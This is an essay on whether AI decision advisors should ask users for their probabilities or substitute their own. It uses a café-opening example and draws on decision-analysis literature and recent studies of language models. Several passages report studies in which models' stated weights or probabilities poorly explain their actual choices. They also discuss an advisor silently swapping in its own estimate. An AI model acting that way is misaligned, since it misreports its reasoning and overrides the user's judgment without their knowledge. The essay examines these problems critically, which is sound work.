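# Should AI Advisors Ask for the User's Probabilities or Supply Their Own?

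## What an advisor does with a probability

Decision analysis is a formal method for making hard choices. An analyst lists the options, assigns a probability to each uncertain outcome and a value to each result, and works out which option is best given those inputs. The term caught on in the 1960s, and oil companies and drug makers now use the method routinely (Dyer and Smith, 2021, *Innovations in the Science and Practice of Decision Analysis*). The analysis serves the decision maker, who has the authority to decide and is responsible for the decision.

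Human analysts usually get the probabilities for a decision by elicitation, which means drawing out a person's own judgment of how likely something is and expressing it as a probability. Many people now take their decisions to an AI system instead. ITPro's *OpenAI just revealed what people really use ChatGPT for* reports that nearly half of users in OpenAI's 2025 ChatGPT study were asking for information to inform decisions. An AI advisor can also elicit probabilities, but it can produce its own for almost any question in seconds, and using its number instead of the user's can reverse the advice.

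### Probability as a statement of what someone knows

Decision analysts treat a probability as a description of someone's knowledge, not a property of the event. *A Manual for Encoding Probability Distributions* (Staël von Holstein and Matheson, 1978), written for analysts at the research institute SRI International, calls it "an encoding of information". Two people with different information can therefore give different probabilities for the same event without either being mistaken, and each should revise that number on learning something relevant. The manual defines information as anything that causes a person to change a probability.

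The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* describes the mathematician Bruno de Finetti's classic way to measure a degree of belief. A person's degree of belief in an event is the price, in dollars, at which they would either buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Someone who would buy or sell the ticket at 60 cents has a probability of 0.6. Real people may have a range of acceptable prices rather than a single one.

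A person's probabilities still have to be consistent with each other. Someone who would pay 60 cents for a ticket that returns $1 on success, and another 60 cents for one that returns $1 on failure, would spend $1.20 to get back exactly $1. Those prices break the rules of probability, but the rules don't determine which one should change. Some philosophers want a stricter standard. Timothy Williamson holds that how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis doesn't depend on what anyone believes. On that view, two people who share all their evidence and still disagree can't both be right, though people with different evidence can.

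A user and an AI will nearly always have different evidence, and they may also use it differently. Dyer and Smith describe the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo's distinction between an inside view, which works from the plan and obstacles in the particular case, and an outside view, which starts from the statistics of similar cases. Someone who knows the street, the landlord and the staff will tend towards the inside view. An AI that has a few paragraphs about this business and a great deal of text about others is better equipped to take the outside view. Even the same person can give a different answer depending on which view they take. In an experiment that Dyer and Smith recount, people asked for the chance that the Chicago Bulls would win a particular basketball game gave 0.72 on average. When the question listed that game as one of three between the same teams, the average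 was 0.63.

### The second café

Suppose a café owner is deciding whether to open a second café. The owner would gain 200,000 if it succeeds, lose 100,000 if it fails, and gain or lose nothing by not opening it. The owner thinks the chance of success is 0.6, and the AI advisor's estimate is 0.25.

The expected value of an option is the sum of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. It is the average result the owner would get if the same gamble came round many times. On the owner's number, opening is worth

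0.6 × 200,000 − 0.4 × 100,000 = +80,000

and on the AI's number it is worth

0.25 × 200,000 − 0.75 × 100,000 = −25,000.

Staying put is worth 0 either way, so changing only the probability, from the owner's to the AI's, changes the better choice from opening to staying put.

Opening and staying are equally good at some probability between the two numbers, called the threshold probability. Above it, acting has the higher expected value. Setting the expected gain equal to the expected loss, p × 200,000 = (1 − p) × 100,000, gives a threshold of p = 1/3. In general, the threshold is the possible loss divided by the sum of the possible loss and the possible gain. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) writes the same rule in terms of two mistakes, acting when one should have held back and holding back when one should have acted. In one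 of its examples, unnecessary support for a student counts as a loss of 100 and failing to prevent a dropout counts as a loss of 1,000, so a college should step in once the chance of dropping out passes 100/1,100, or about 9%.

Medicine has its own version of this threshold, which *The threshold model revisited* credits to Pauker and Kassirer. It is the probability of disease at which a doctor or patient is indifferent between treating and not treating. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* gives it as 1/(1 + benefit/harm). The café's possible benefit is twice its possible harm, so the formula again gives 1/3.

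A disagreement about probability changes the decision only when the two estimates fall on opposite sides of the threshold. An AI estimate of 0.4 would be far from the owner's 0.6, but both exceed 1/3, so both favour opening. Estimates of 0.35 and 0.32 favour different decisions, but little is at stake between them because the expected values of opening are +5,000 and −4,000. Each percentage point changes the owner's expected value by 3,000, so the gap between 0.6 and 0.25 is worth 105,000.

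### Probabilities and values

Money is often a poor measure of what the owner cares about, though the calculation so far has used it as one. A loss of 100,000 might force one owner to give up a holiday and another to give up a house. An outcome's value is how much it matters to the person who will live with it, which is separate from how likely it is. Decision theorists call a numerical value of this kind a utility.

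The owner's values affect the threshold for opening, but not the probability of success. Suppose failure would hurt this owner as much as a loss of 300,000 would hurt someone richer. The threshold rises to 300,000/500,000, or 0.6, and an owner who was confidently in favour of opening is now exactly undecided, even though their belief about the café hasn't changed. Or suppose the loss is still 100,000, but the owner has wanted a second café for twenty years and success would be worth 400,000 to them. The threshold falls to 0.2, so this owner could accept the AI's probability of 0.25 and still have good reason to open.

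Doctors also need more certainty for some treatments than for others. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* contrasts treating malaria with giving chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion. Clinicians may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but they want to be nearly certain before giving chemotherapy.

An advisor that doesn't know the user's values has no threshold to compare a probability with, and so no grounds for a recommendation. AI models can fail to detect that this information is missing. Yamin and colleagues tested six small language models on decision problems. Half the problems stated how bad each of the two possible errors would be, and the rest had an irrelevant sentence of similar length in place of one or both statements. When the models had to answer without working through the problem first, they correctly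 identified which statements were present or missing in only 11% to 43% of problems. After training on the task, they did so in at least 85%.

### How to score a probability

If the owner gives the café a 0.6 probability of succeeding and it fails, the owner wasn't necessarily wrong, since an event with a 60% chance doesn't happen four times in ten. Judging a source of probabilities takes a record of many forecasts, and there are two common ways to evaluate that record.

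A person is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the person's probabilities imply, so that about 70% of the events given a 70% probability happen. This can be checked by grouping events by the probability the person gave them and counting how many happened. In the typical pattern that Staël von Holstein and Matheson draw, events given a 20% probability happen closer to 35% of the time. Dyer and Smith give an example of overconfidence from the other end of the scale, where events given an 80% probability happen only 60% of the time.

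A forecaster can be well calibrated and know very little. Imagine ten new cafés, of which three succeed. One forecaster gives every café a 0.3 chance of success, which is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which to open. Another gives 0.8 to the three that succeed and 0.1 to the seven that fail. The second forecaster is less well calibrated, because all of the cafés given 0.8 succeeded and none of those given 0.1 did, but was closer to the truth about every café. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* cite the philosopher James M. Joyce for this objection to calibration as a measure.

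The Brier score reflects this difference. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. The first forecaster scores 0.21 and the second 0.019. Someone who always answered 0.5 would score 0.25.

The score comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, gave an example of ten forecasts in which it rained three times. The forecaster scored 0.19, while forecasting 0.3 every time would have scored 0.42. Brier added the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain", which doubles the figures; in the form defined above they are 0.095 and 0.21. He wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by reporting probabilities they didn't believe, and this one has that property. An owner who believes the probability is 0.6 can expect a score of 0.24 by reporting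 0.6, and 0.40 by claiming to be certain.

The score for a single café doesn't show whose probability was better founded. If the café succeeds, the owner's forecast scores 0.16 and the AI's 0.56; if it fails, the owner's scores 0.36 and the AI's 0.06. Either way, the better score goes to whoever gave the actual outcome the higher probability.

### Four things an advisor can do

When the owner asks whether to open, the AI can ask for the owner's probability and keep its own out of the analysis. It takes the owner's 0.6, calculates the expected value of +80,000 and the threshold of 1/3, and advises opening. Decision analysts have long worked this way, usually through a structured interview. The AI contributes the questions and the arithmetic, so if the owner's 0.6 is too optimistic, the expected value will be too high.

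The AI can also supply its own estimate by showing its 0.25 beside the owner's 0.6. The owner then sees two expected values with opposite signs and knows that the choice depends on whether the chance of success is above 1/3. The owner still decides which number to use, and can keep the 0.6, abandon it or move partway toward 0.25. Some tools exist mainly to produce such estimates. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes a program that leads ordinary AI models through a long research process before they forecast. Such estimates deserve some attention, because professional forecasters beat the best AI systems by only a statistically insignificant margin in a summer 2026 contest (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

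Substitution goes further, because the advisor uses its own probability in place of the user's in the analysis, whether or not it tells the user. If it does tell the user, it might note that the analysis uses 0.25 rather than 0.6 and that opening therefore loses 25,000 on average. The owner can then see the change and dispute it. Human analysts have had a similar option for decades. Staël von Holstein and Matheson consider a subject who assigns a probability of 0.20 to events that happen 35% of the time, and note that an analyst could simply enter 0.35 whenever that subject says 0.20. In practice they almost always trained the subject instead, because the subject would object to an interviewer, or even a superior, changing the judgment. Their manual does allow a decision maker to appoint an expert and then accept or modify the expert's number. An owner does something similar by telling the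 AI to use its own figure, but not by entering 0.6 and getting back an analysis based on 0.25.

The AI can also just advise the owner to stay put. That advice still depends on the 0.25, but the owner sees neither that probability nor how the AI weighed gain against loss, and the owner's 0.6 isn't used. A probability of 0.25 leads to "stay put" under the owner's own threshold of 1/3. So does a probability of 0.6 if the advisor treats every unit lost as four, since that raises the threshold to 2/3. An owner who hears only the recommendation can't tell whether the AI doubts the café or is more cautious about money than the owner is.

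In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked AI models for a probability and, separately, a decision in medical diagnosis, then calculated which weights on missed illness, false alarms and deferral best explained the decisions. They also asked the models what weights they were using, but the answers were poor guides to the decisions. For GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, the weights it described fitted 24% of its decisions, while the weights inferred from its behaviour fitted 82%. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, but the result is a reason not to rely on asking an advisor afterwards what it was weighing. The models' decisions were more consistent when the prompt included their own earlier probability estimate. A single set of weights then fitted 85% to 100% of the decisions, compared with 61% to 82% without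 it.

An AI's advice also does not always follow from the probability it states. In the study of small models, when the models answered without written reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability in the same answer, as if the AI had reported 0.25 for the café and recommended opening it. Working through the payoffs first cut this to between 5% and 8% for three of the six models. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) reports that, in diagnosis tests, stated probabilities often failed to capture everything that guided a model's choice, although the gap was small for the strongest models.

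There are three main positions on what an AI advisor should do by default. The first is that it should ask for the user's probability and base its analysis on that. The second is that it should give its own estimate and advise from it. The third is that it should show the user both numbers, perhaps with a figure that combines them by a stated rule.

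## The case for asking the user

The oldest argument for asking users for their probabilities is that the decision maker is responsible for the decision, so the analysis must rest on that person's beliefs and preferences (Staël von Holstein and Matheson). The café owner will sign the lease and lose 100,000 if the café fails. An expected value calculated from someone else's probability shows what that person would do with the owner's money.

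Some decision analysts also treat asking the user as a matter of rights. A paper by Ronald Howard in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (Howard and Matheson, 1984) starts from the premise that each person alone may make or delegate decisions about risks to their own life or well-being. In another paper, Howard imagines offering someone money to take a pill that might kill them. His calculation uses the probability of death that this person assigns.

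Howard was writing about health and safety, and a lease has lower stakes than a lethal pill. His premise also establishes only who may decide, not where the probability should come from. When one party wants to impose a risk on another, Howard would ask the person at risk for their preferences and experts for the size of the risk.

### When the decision maker names an expert

Similarly, Staël von Holstein and Matheson provide for appointing an expert when somebody else has more relevant information about an uncertainty than the decision maker. In their sample interview, which closely follows a real one, the company ACME is deciding whether to launch a machine called THETA, and an analyst interviews Ed Smallcastle from the marketing department about future sales. At the end, Smallcastle asks to see his boss's probabilities, since the boss has to commit to the project. The analyst replies that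 the boss plans to rely almost completely on Smallcastle's.

The owner could arguably name an AI as an expert. The manual's glossary defines an expert as a person, but people consult experts for their information, and an AI may well know more than the owner about how second cafés fare. On that reading, the clause allows an AI to supply an estimate when the owner asks for one, provided the owner can still change it, but does not support supplying one by default.

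Experts also have to go through the same interview as anyone else, because their first answers tend to be overconfident. AI models tend to be overconfident too. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) tested how well language models could state ranges for unknown quantities and found that the true values fell outside the ranges far too often. Larger models were more accurate, but more reasoning effort brought no consistent gain in accuracy or calibration. An analyst who accepted an AI as the expert would have good reason to question it as hard as Smallcastle.

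One of the last questions in the manual is whether the subject would bet in line with the probabilities they have just given. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* describes a similar test for AI models. If a model's stated probability is the belief behind its choices, anyone who already knows that probability should learn nothing more about the outcome from seeing what the model chose. If the choice still helps to predict the outcome, the model was using information that its stated probability left out.

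Some software already uses language models in place of human experts. Kportufe (2026), in *LLM-Based Bayesian Prior Elicitation Wizard*, documents one such program, ElicitationWizard. The user can consult several models, and the program either averages their answers or takes them through the Delphi method, in which panel members see feedback on the panel's estimates and then revise their own. Kportufe does not report any test of how good the estimates are.

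*Scalable Delphi* (2026) goes further. Language models play all the experts and the mediator, and people only specify the problem. Each panel member has a different persona, to replace the variety of expertise on a human panel. A persona can change how a model weighs the information it has, but it can't add any about the owner's street. Under the 1978 clause, such a panel's number would also be only a proposal until the decision maker accepted it.

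### The interview before the number

Staël von Holstein and Matheson divide the interview into five phases: motivating, structuring, conditioning, encoding and verifying. A typical interview takes 30 to 90 minutes. The subject gives most of the numbers during encoding, and in about half of all cases the first three phases take longer than encoding does.

In the motivating phase, the analyst explains the task and looks for reasons the subject might bias the answer. A project manager may overstate a project's prospects to protect its funding, and a sales manager may understate future sales to beat the forecast. Smallcastle had both motives. He boasted that he beat his own sales estimates by 400% every year, and he wanted management to approve THETA. The analyst assured him that a probability isn't a commitment to a target. The café owner has no boss, but someone who has wanted a second café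 for twenty years also has a motive to bias the answer, and the advisor should find that out before asking for a number.

Structuring means defining exactly what the probability is about. A question passes the standard check, the clairvoyance test, if someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it meant. "The price of wheat in 1980" fails because the clairvoyant would need to know the quantity, type, day and exchange, all of which could change the "closing price of 10,000 bushels in Chicago on 30 June 1980", which passes. "The second café succeeds" also fails, since the owner might mean that it survives, makes a profit or earns back what it cost to open. "Three years after opening, the café has earned more than it cost" comes much closer to passing. The test is especially useful before two parties compare probabilities. If the owner's 0.6 is the chance of staying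 open and the AI's 0.25 is the chance of recovering the investment, they may not disagree.

In the conditioning phase the analyst draws out what the subject knows. People tend to give the outside view too little weight, so the analyst asks the subject to name a class of similar cases, give its average and say how well anyone can predict which cases will do better. Smallcastle said that sales of comparable machines had beaten the original forecast about half the time, and could be four times the forecast or a tenth of it. When prediction is that hard, the subject should move an estimate that is far from the average towards it. For the owner, the class might be second branches opened by independent cafés.

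The analyst also asks the subject to imagine that an extreme outcome has already happened and to explain it. People find this easy, and their explanations bring out knowledge and assumptions that they hadn't mentioned. Smallcastle first said THETA could sell at most 2,000 machines in a year. When the analyst asked what might push sales higher, Smallcastle mentioned inventory control, which revealed that all his figures had covered only the accounting market. He raised his maximum to 3,000 after including the other markets. For a yes-or-no event, the manual recommends a story for each outcome, partly because people start from fifty-fifty and don't move far enough from it. The owner might picture the café closing in its second year because the manager of the first café quit, and then thriving because an office block opened across the road.

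These conversations reveal private information, which the user has and the advisor does not. Early in the interview, Smallcastle mentions that he has 100 orders for THETA in his drawer. An outside forecaster could have studied the market for months without learning that. Similarly, the owner might know that a landlord has privately offered half the usual rent.

Private information is a reason to ask the user questions, but it doesn't by itself show that the AI should ask for a probability. The AI could ask for the facts and make its own estimate. The manual suggests a reason to ask for the probability as well. People are usually unaware of the cues behind their judgments, so an owner can't list everything that makes a site feel promising, and their probability may reflect some of what the list leaves out. It may also reflect biases they haven't noticed.

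### From a bet to a probability

In SRI's experience, most people find it hard to state a probability directly, and many who prefer to do so have little confidence in their first numbers. Staël von Holstein and Matheson therefore begin the encoding phase with bets. Their favourite tool is the probability wheel, a disk with orange and blue sectors whose relative sizes the analyst can change. A fixed pointer shows which colour comes up when the disk stops spinning.

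For the café, the analyst might start with a wheel that is 10% orange and offer the owner a choice of two bets. One pays 1,000 if the café succeeds, and the other pays 1,000 if the pointer lands on orange. The owner bets on the café. When the wheel is 90% orange, the owner bets on the wheel. These first two choices are meant to be easy, so that the owner gets used to the game. The owner then bets on the café at 50% orange and on the wheel at 70%. At 60% the owner can't choose between the bets, so their probability that the café will succeed is 0.6.

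The decision may need less precision than that. The threshold is 1/3, so the analyst could set a third of the wheel to orange. If the owner would clearly rather bet on the café than on orange, the owner's probability is above 1/3, and the choice is the same whether it is 0.55 or 0.65. An owner who hesitates needs a longer interview.

For a quantity with many possible values, such as the café's first-year takings, the manual also describes the interval technique. The analyst splits the range of possible takings in two, asks which part the owner would rather bet on, and moves the dividing point until the owner has no preference between the two parts. That point is the median, with a 50% chance on either side. Splitting each half the same way gives the quartiles, which mark off the lowest and highest quarters of the probability. The owner should then be equally willing to bet that takings will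 fall between the quartiles or outside them.

Staël von Holstein and Matheson prefer to use intervals to check answers from the wheel, because people answering interval questions tend to anchor on the median and put the quartiles too close to it. Smallcastle did this, and his interval answers implied a much narrower range of sales than his wheel answers, so the analyst went back to the wheel to find out which he believed.

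In the last phase, verifying, the analyst shows the subject what their answers imply. Smallcastle had first given a 10% chance of selling more than 3,000 machines, and later a 5% chance of selling more than 2,500. Those can't both be right, since any year with sales above 3,000 also has sales above 2,500. When the analyst pointed this out, he lowered the first figure. Someone who has given only a single probability of 0.6 has less to cross-check, but could consider whether a 40% chance of failure also sounds right.

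### Keeping the advisor's number out of the question

Staël von Holstein and Matheson warn that any value the interviewer mentions can become an anchor, particularly when the subject is very unsure. Units matter too, because someone who has to answer in millions of dollars will usually guess too low if the true figure is in billions. They advise interviewers not to supply numbers that might act as anchors, and to let subjects choose their own scale. At ACME, the analyst planned to interview five people separately before bringing them together to discuss their differences.

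An AI that followed this advice would ask for the owner's probability before showing its own estimate of 0.25. An owner who sees the 0.25 might move toward it because the AI knows something useful, or simply because it was the first number they saw. Unless the owner gave a number beforehand, it will be hard to tell which happened. Researchers have since run experiments on people who see an AI's number first, but the analysts' argument doesn't depend on the exact size of the effect. The argument is a good one for asking first, though it doesn't show that the AI should withhold its estimate once the owner has answered.

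The manual's interviewers do use numbers. They have to name sales figures to ask about them, they propose extreme values, and they sometimes introduce a second anchor to counteract the first. They also bring up experience with similar cases when the subject has neglected it. By that standard, an AI could mention how often second branches succeed, as long as it didn't give a probability for this one. But the distinction is thin, because an owner who has little else to go on and hears that 30% of such branches succeed will probably give an answer close to 30%.

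### A computer interviewer in 1972

SRI had already tried to automate the interview. Staël von Holstein and Matheson reproduce a session from 16 November 1972 with its Probability Encoding Program, in which Staël von Holstein was the subject. The uncertain quantity was projected sales, which he said would lie between 100 and 500. The program used the interval technique: it printed two or three ranges, he ranked them by which he would rather bet on, and it moved the boundaries until he found the ranges equally likely. The session took about 25 minutes and cost around $9.

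Seven sets of questions located five points on Staël von Holstein's probability distribution for sales, each of them twice. His two answers for the median were 180 and 179, but his answers for the 5/6 fractile, the level he thought sales had a one-in-six chance of exceeding, were 230 and 290. Although he was an expert on elicitation, he had given two quite different accounts of his own optimism within half an hour. The program printed both figures side by side and left him to reconcile them.

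The program caught the inconsistency but didn't help him resolve it. A human analyst would have asked what he had in mind each time. According to the manual, computer interviews almost always produce distributions that are too narrow, because there is no other person to provide a balancing effect, and only people who have had several real interviews about similar quantities should use them. Staël von Holstein and Matheson make an exception for decisions that aren't important enough to justify an interviewer's time. Most decisions that people take to a chatbot probably fall under that exception, since few café owners, for example, would hire a decision analyst.

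Unlike the 1972 program, a modern AI model can also ask why the two answers differ, understand the reply and follow it up. That weakens the old objection, but it doesn't show that talking with an AI stops people from giving ranges that are too narrow. Testing that would require comparing the ranges people give an AI interviewer with what later happens.

### Whose problem it is

The manual treats the interview mainly as a way of measuring what someone believes. Phillips (2025) gives the client a larger part in a later account, *Decision Analysis for Practitioners*, which draws on more than fifty years of work with organisations. Phillips borrows three kinds of consulting relationship from the management scholar Edgar Schein. The consultant can be an expert who supplies information, a doctor who diagnoses and prescribes, or a process consultant who helps clients solve the problem themselves.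 Phillips wants the analyst to be a process consultant. The client owns both the problem and the solution, and the analyst should never tell the client what to do, even if the client wants to be told.

In one of Phillips's cases, a company had paid a consultancy to interview its staff, build a model without them and recommend the best course of action. The company felt the consultants had missed the real problem, which was whether and how to expand its factories. Phillips brought the same people together to build a model themselves, and they chose to refurbish an existing factory instead of building a new one.

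Phillips also argues that a model only has to be *requisite*, meaning good enough in form and content to resolve the problem. One sign of this is that the people building it have stopped having new intuitions about the problem. His first published case concerned a British manufacturer whose best-selling product had nearly killed a user. The board had spent eleven months rejecting any change to the design. Phillips built a decision tree with the managers, who agreed on the probabilities. When board members disputed particular figures, he changed them and ran the model again. The old design came out ahead only if three of the changes were made together, and no member believed all three. The board approved the new design at that meeting.

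The café may be just as easy to settle. If the owner says 0.6, the owner's sister says 0.45 and the bank manager says 0.4, all three favour opening, so they don't need to agree on a number. Only a probability below 1/3 would change the advice, and a process consultant would ask what the owner would have to believe for the chance to be that low. Phillips lets consultants draw on what they have learned from similar clients, but only by asking a question, and not too early, in case the client starts to depend on them. An AI working this way might ask, "Have you thought about whether the new café will take customers from the old one?" rather than start by giving its own probability of 0.25.

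Phillips's evidence is his own cases, with no comparison group. They show that clients reached decisions and felt better about them, but not that they decided well. One client, the head of Britain's largest computer company, had £200 million to allocate. He tried several assumptions in the model, said he now knew what to do and told Phillips to close the computer. Phillips writes that he still doesn't know what the man decided.

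### AI models in the analyst's role

Researchers have made the most visible progress in automating the structuring phase. An influence diagram is a drawing of a decision problem in which arrows connect choices, uncertainties and the things the decision maker values. *Graph-Grammar Assistance for Automated Generation of Influence Diagrams* (Egar, 2013) describes an older program that used fixed rules to turn a list of a patient's concerns into such a diagram, leaving the probabilities and values for decision analysts to assess afterwards.

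*LAMDA* ("Large Language Model as Decision Analyst") does this from ordinary text. It prompts a language model for the parts of the diagram, checks them and has the model redo any that are faulty. On a set of typical decision problems written by its developers, it made better decisions than language models working alone or reasoning step by step. The developers also applied it to disease-control experts' discussions of a hypothetical pandemic, and they recommend that people review and refine the diagrams. The results show that a model can pick out the important factors from what people have already written or said. Helping someone form a well-considered probability is a different skill, though developers can also train models to ask questions.

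An AI that asks for the user's probability must then use it properly, but its advice can change with how the probability is worded. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models 240 scenarios about health, money, careers and legal rights. Each scenario appeared in two equivalent versions, one giving the chance of a good outcome ("60% chance of success") and the other the chance of not getting it ("40% chance of not succeeding"). The models could answer yes, no or uncertain. In 32.4% of cases, the answer changed with the wording.

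Only 0.63% of cases flipped between yes and no, and 98.1% of the changes were into or out of "uncertain". The most common change was from "uncertain" when the prompt mentioned success to "no" when it mentioned failure. Chance variation explains little of this. In a follow-up with three of the models, repeating the same wording changed the answer about 7% of the time, compared with 34% for switching between the two wordings. An owner who thinks in terms of failure could therefore get more pessimistic advice than one who has the same belief but thinks in terms of success.

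Stating the chances of both success and failure in the prompt worked best. When Zhang and colleagues did this, the rate at which the three models changed their answers with the wording fell from 34.2% to 6.7%. Telling the models to look past the wording reduced it only to 22.8%. Staël von Holstein and Matheson similarly liked the probability wheel because its two colours show the chance of failure along with the chance of success. AI companies have since released newer models than the seven tested, and most of the scenarios didn't fully describe the user's values, so those had no clearly right answer. An advisor that knows the owner's gains and losses can also compare 0.6 with the threshold of 1/3, and the result is the same under either wording.

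### If the answers are biased

One objection to asking users for their probabilities is that people are bad at estimating them. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt (2015), in *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis*, point out that analysts often justify their methods by citing flaws in human judgment, but those methods rely on human judgments that can have the same flaws.

The analysts reply that good questioning can remove or reduce many biases. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt sort these biases by how hard they are to correct. People sometimes rate two events together as more likely than one of them alone, but few insist on it once someone explains the mistake. People who ignore how common something is do better when the analyst asks for that frequency separately. Overconfidence, anchoring and the habit of giving similar probabilities to everything on a list are harder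 to correct. Motivational biases, in which people's hopes or interests affect their estimates, are all hard to correct.

The best support for this reply comes from experiments that compare ways of asking. Two studies that Montibeller and von Winterfeldt cite found that people were less overconfident when they were given a value and asked for its probability than when they were given a probability and asked for a value. SRI's analysts normally used the wheel in the first way, and the interval technique works in the second, so these experiments support the order that the manual recommends. *A Least-Squares Approach to Sample-Based Prior Elicitation* (2026) cites an experiment by Goldstein and Rothschild in which people built a whole distribution on a graphical display of frequencies. Statistics calculated from those displays were more accurate than the ones people gave directly. Another experiment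 found that thinking of reasons why an anchor might be wrong reduces its influence, and the manual's imagined outcomes serve roughly the same purpose.

The rest of the evidence is weaker. Training tools meant to reduce overconfidence have had limited success. The studies of question formats dealt with ranges for uncertain quantities, whereas the owner has to give one probability for a yes-or-no event. Each experiment tested a single technique, so none shows that a full five-phase interview gives better probabilities than a few minutes' thought. For that claim, the manual relies largely on its authors' experience.

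Wishful thinking is probably the café owner's biggest problem, and it's the one elicitation helps with least. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt recommend offering hypothetical bets against the outcome the person wants, looking realistically at each step toward it, and consulting several experts with different points of view. An AI can offer the bets and go through the steps while keeping its own estimate out of the analysis. But the owner has no panel of experts, and if the AI provides the second point of view, it is supplying its own judgment as well as asking for the owner's.

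An interview is also limited by what the user knows. Staël von Holstein and Matheson define bias as a gap between what subjects say and what they know. They treat accuracy, meaning how close the probabilities come to what happens, separately because it depends on the subject's knowledge. A perfect interview would therefore recover the owner's real belief, free of anchors and office politics, but that belief would not take into account figures on how second cafés do if the owner had never seen them.

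### How the questions shape the answer

An advisor can influence an analysis even if it keeps its own numbers out. Phillips tells analysts that everything they do is an intervention, including staying silent, and he illustrates this with a mistake of his own. He was helping a group of radiologists compare the agents that make MRI scans clearer, and they couldn't agree on how much weight to give each benefit and harm. He asked them to think of a typical patient, as he had done with drug regulators. They did, but then objected that the result wouldn't apply to many of their real patients. Unlike regulators, who decide for populations, radiologists decide for one person at a time. The group ended up with eight kinds of patient and a different set of weights for each.

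The layout of a question can also change the probabilities people give. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt report that when people assign probabilities to the branches of a fault tree, a diagram of the ways something can go wrong, their answers depend on which branches the analyst has drawn. Suppose an AI lists two ways for the café to succeed and six ways for it to fail, and the owner spreads the probability evenly. Success gets 2/8, or 0.25. If the AI had grouped the failures under two headings, success would have got 2/4, or 0.5. Few people would spread their probabilities so evenly, but here the AI's choice of headings moves the answer across the threshold, even though the AI never supplies a probability.

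A sensible breakdown can have just as large an effect. The AI might point out that the new café needs four things: a lease on the expected terms, a good manager, enough customers, and no harm to the first café. The owner gives the first a probability of 0.75, and each of the others 0.75 assuming the earlier ones have gone well. The chance of all four is 0.75⁴, or about 0.32, although the same owner said 0.6 when asked about success as a whole. At 0.32, the expected value of opening is roughly −5,000.

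The lower figure may well be the better one, since people often underestimate how much several small risks add up. But the AI chose the four conditions, and a different list would have given a different number. The owner can at least see the list and remove a condition or argue that the café could survive without it.

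## The case for giving the AI's own estimate

The café owner wants to open if the probability of success is above 1/3, a threshold set by the owner's own gains and losses. A more accurate estimate of that probability will lead the owner to the right choice more often. If the AI has a better estimate than the owner's and withholds it, it leaves the owner to make a worse decision by the owner's own values.

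This argument is consistent with much of what the decision analysts say about responsibility. The owner still makes the decision and says what each outcome is worth. The analysts also let a decision maker name a better-informed expert, and an AI is an expert that almost anyone can afford to consult. But the argument depends on a factual claim, that the AI's probability is better than the user's for the decision at hand.

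### What a wrong probability costs

If 0.25 is right, meaning that a quarter of the cafés in this situation would succeed, an owner who acts on 0.6 opens and loses 25,000 on average compared with not opening. If 0.6 is right, an owner who defers to the AI's 0.25 doesn't open and misses an average gain of 80,000.

For this owner, deferring to a mistaken AI costs over three times as much as ignoring a correct one. An owner who thinks the two numbers equally likely to be right should still open, because the average of +80,000 and −25,000 is +27,500. If q is the probability that the AI's number is the right one, staying put is better only when

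q × 25,000 > (1 − q) × 80,000,

which means that q has to exceed 80/105, or about 0.76. Different stakes would give a different answer. If failure cost 200,000 instead of 100,000, opening would lose 100,000 on average at 0.25 and gain 40,000 at 0.6, and the owner should stay put as long as the AI had more than a 29% chance of being right.

A good average score doesn't guarantee good decisions at a particular threshold either. Suppose again that three of ten new cafés succeed. One forecaster gives 0.95 to the three successes and 0.35 to the seven failures, for a Brier score of 0.087. Another gives 0.4 to the successes and 0.3 to the failures and scores 0.171, about twice as bad. But an investor with a threshold of 1/3 who followed the first forecaster would open all ten cafés and lose 100,000 overall. If she followed the second, she would open only the three that succeed and gain 600,000.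 The first forecaster would usually be the better guide over many decisions with different thresholds, so forecasting scores are relevant evidence, but they are weaker evidence about any one user's choice.

### An AI that runs the whole analysis

In *DeLLMa* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2025), a language model supplies every number in a decision analysis. The user provides a goal in plain words, a list of options and some background documents. In one example, a farmer in California with ten acres wants to maximise next year's revenue and asks which fruit to plant.

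The model first lists the unknowns that matter, such as the climate and the price of each fruit, with a few plausible values for each. Every combination of values is a possible state of the world. Ten unknowns with three values each give 59,049 states, too many to consider one at a time.

The model then rates each value on a six-step scale from "very likely" to "very unlikely". The program converts the ratings into numbers and rescales them so that the probabilities for each unknown add up to one. It treats the unknowns as independent, which keeps the calculation simple but ignores links between them, such as the effect of drought on yields.

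Liu and colleagues call the third step utility elicitation, although nobody asks the farmer anything more. The program draws states at random according to their probabilities and pairs them with options, such as ten acres of avocados in a continuing drought. The model ranks small batches of these pairs by how well they serve the farmer's stated goal. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical method, turns the rankings into a utility for each pair. In the last step, ordinary code averages the utilities for each option and picks the option with the highest average.

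Liu and colleagues tested DeLLMa on 120 farming problems, one for every combination of two or more out of seven fruits. The model received a US Department of Agriculture report from September 2021, and the correct answer was the fruit with the highest price times yield in the following year. In another 120 problems, the model used two years of monthly prices to predict which of several stocks would return the most in December 2023. At its best, DeLLMa chose correctly in 73.3% of the farming problems and 64.2% of the stock problems. OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model that was simply given the question, scored 33.3% and 35.0%. Models without the four-step procedure tended to follow the sentiment of the documents, and with many options they often did worse than random guessing.

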